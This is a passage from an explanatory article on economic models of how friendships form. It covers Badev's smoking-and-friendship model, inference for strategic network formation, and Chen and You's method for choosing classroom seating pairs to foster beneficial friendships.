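Badev handles this by adding random variation in tastes. Students then sometimes move between stable outcomes, and the model assigns a long-run probability to every combination of friendships and smoking. Badev estimates the model by assuming that the observed schools are draws from this long-run distribution, which is a strong assumption because a network can take a very long time to settle.

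The calculation is also enormous, because even ten students have ten smoking decisions and 45 possible friendships, which makes 2⁵⁵ combinations, or about 36 million billion. Badev therefore had to approximate the probabilities by simulation. The simulated schools matched the real ones well on smoking and the number of friends, but a few had so many friendships that the average number of triangles was more than 100 times too high.

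Another approach makes no assumption about which stable outcome people reach. *Single-Network Finite-Sample Inference in Strategic Network Formation Models* (2026) applies it to links alone, using data on high-school students and on people who stream on Twitch, a video site. In both cases, having a friend in common made two people more likely to link, even after accounting for similarity in recorded traits. Adding or removing a few links can therefore change others.

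### Choosing groups by the friendships they create

Researchers have begun to account for how friendships form when they design groups. Chen and You (2026), in *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments*, study how a teacher should seat students in pairs. In the simplest case, the value of seating two students together is the increase in the chance that they become friends, multiplied by what their friendship would add to their combined results. If sitting together raises that chance from 10% to 30%, and the friendship would add half a grade point, the expected gain is 0.1 grade points. If the two would very probably become friends anyway, the gain is close to zero.

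A teacher cannot try every seating plan, since a class of 20 can be divided into pairs in about 655 million ways. Chen and You estimate how seating affects friendship for different kinds of students, and use the estimates to compare plans that nobody has tried. They applied the method to Hungarian classrooms where researchers had assigned seats at random.

The best seating plan depended on the aim. A rule that maximised the number of friendships gave lower-achieving students less access to higher-achieving friends than random seating did. A rule designed to increase that access did so, and also increased the total number of friendships. These gains are predictions from a fitted model, like the 0.053 grade-point gain predicted before the Air Force Academy tried its new squadrons.
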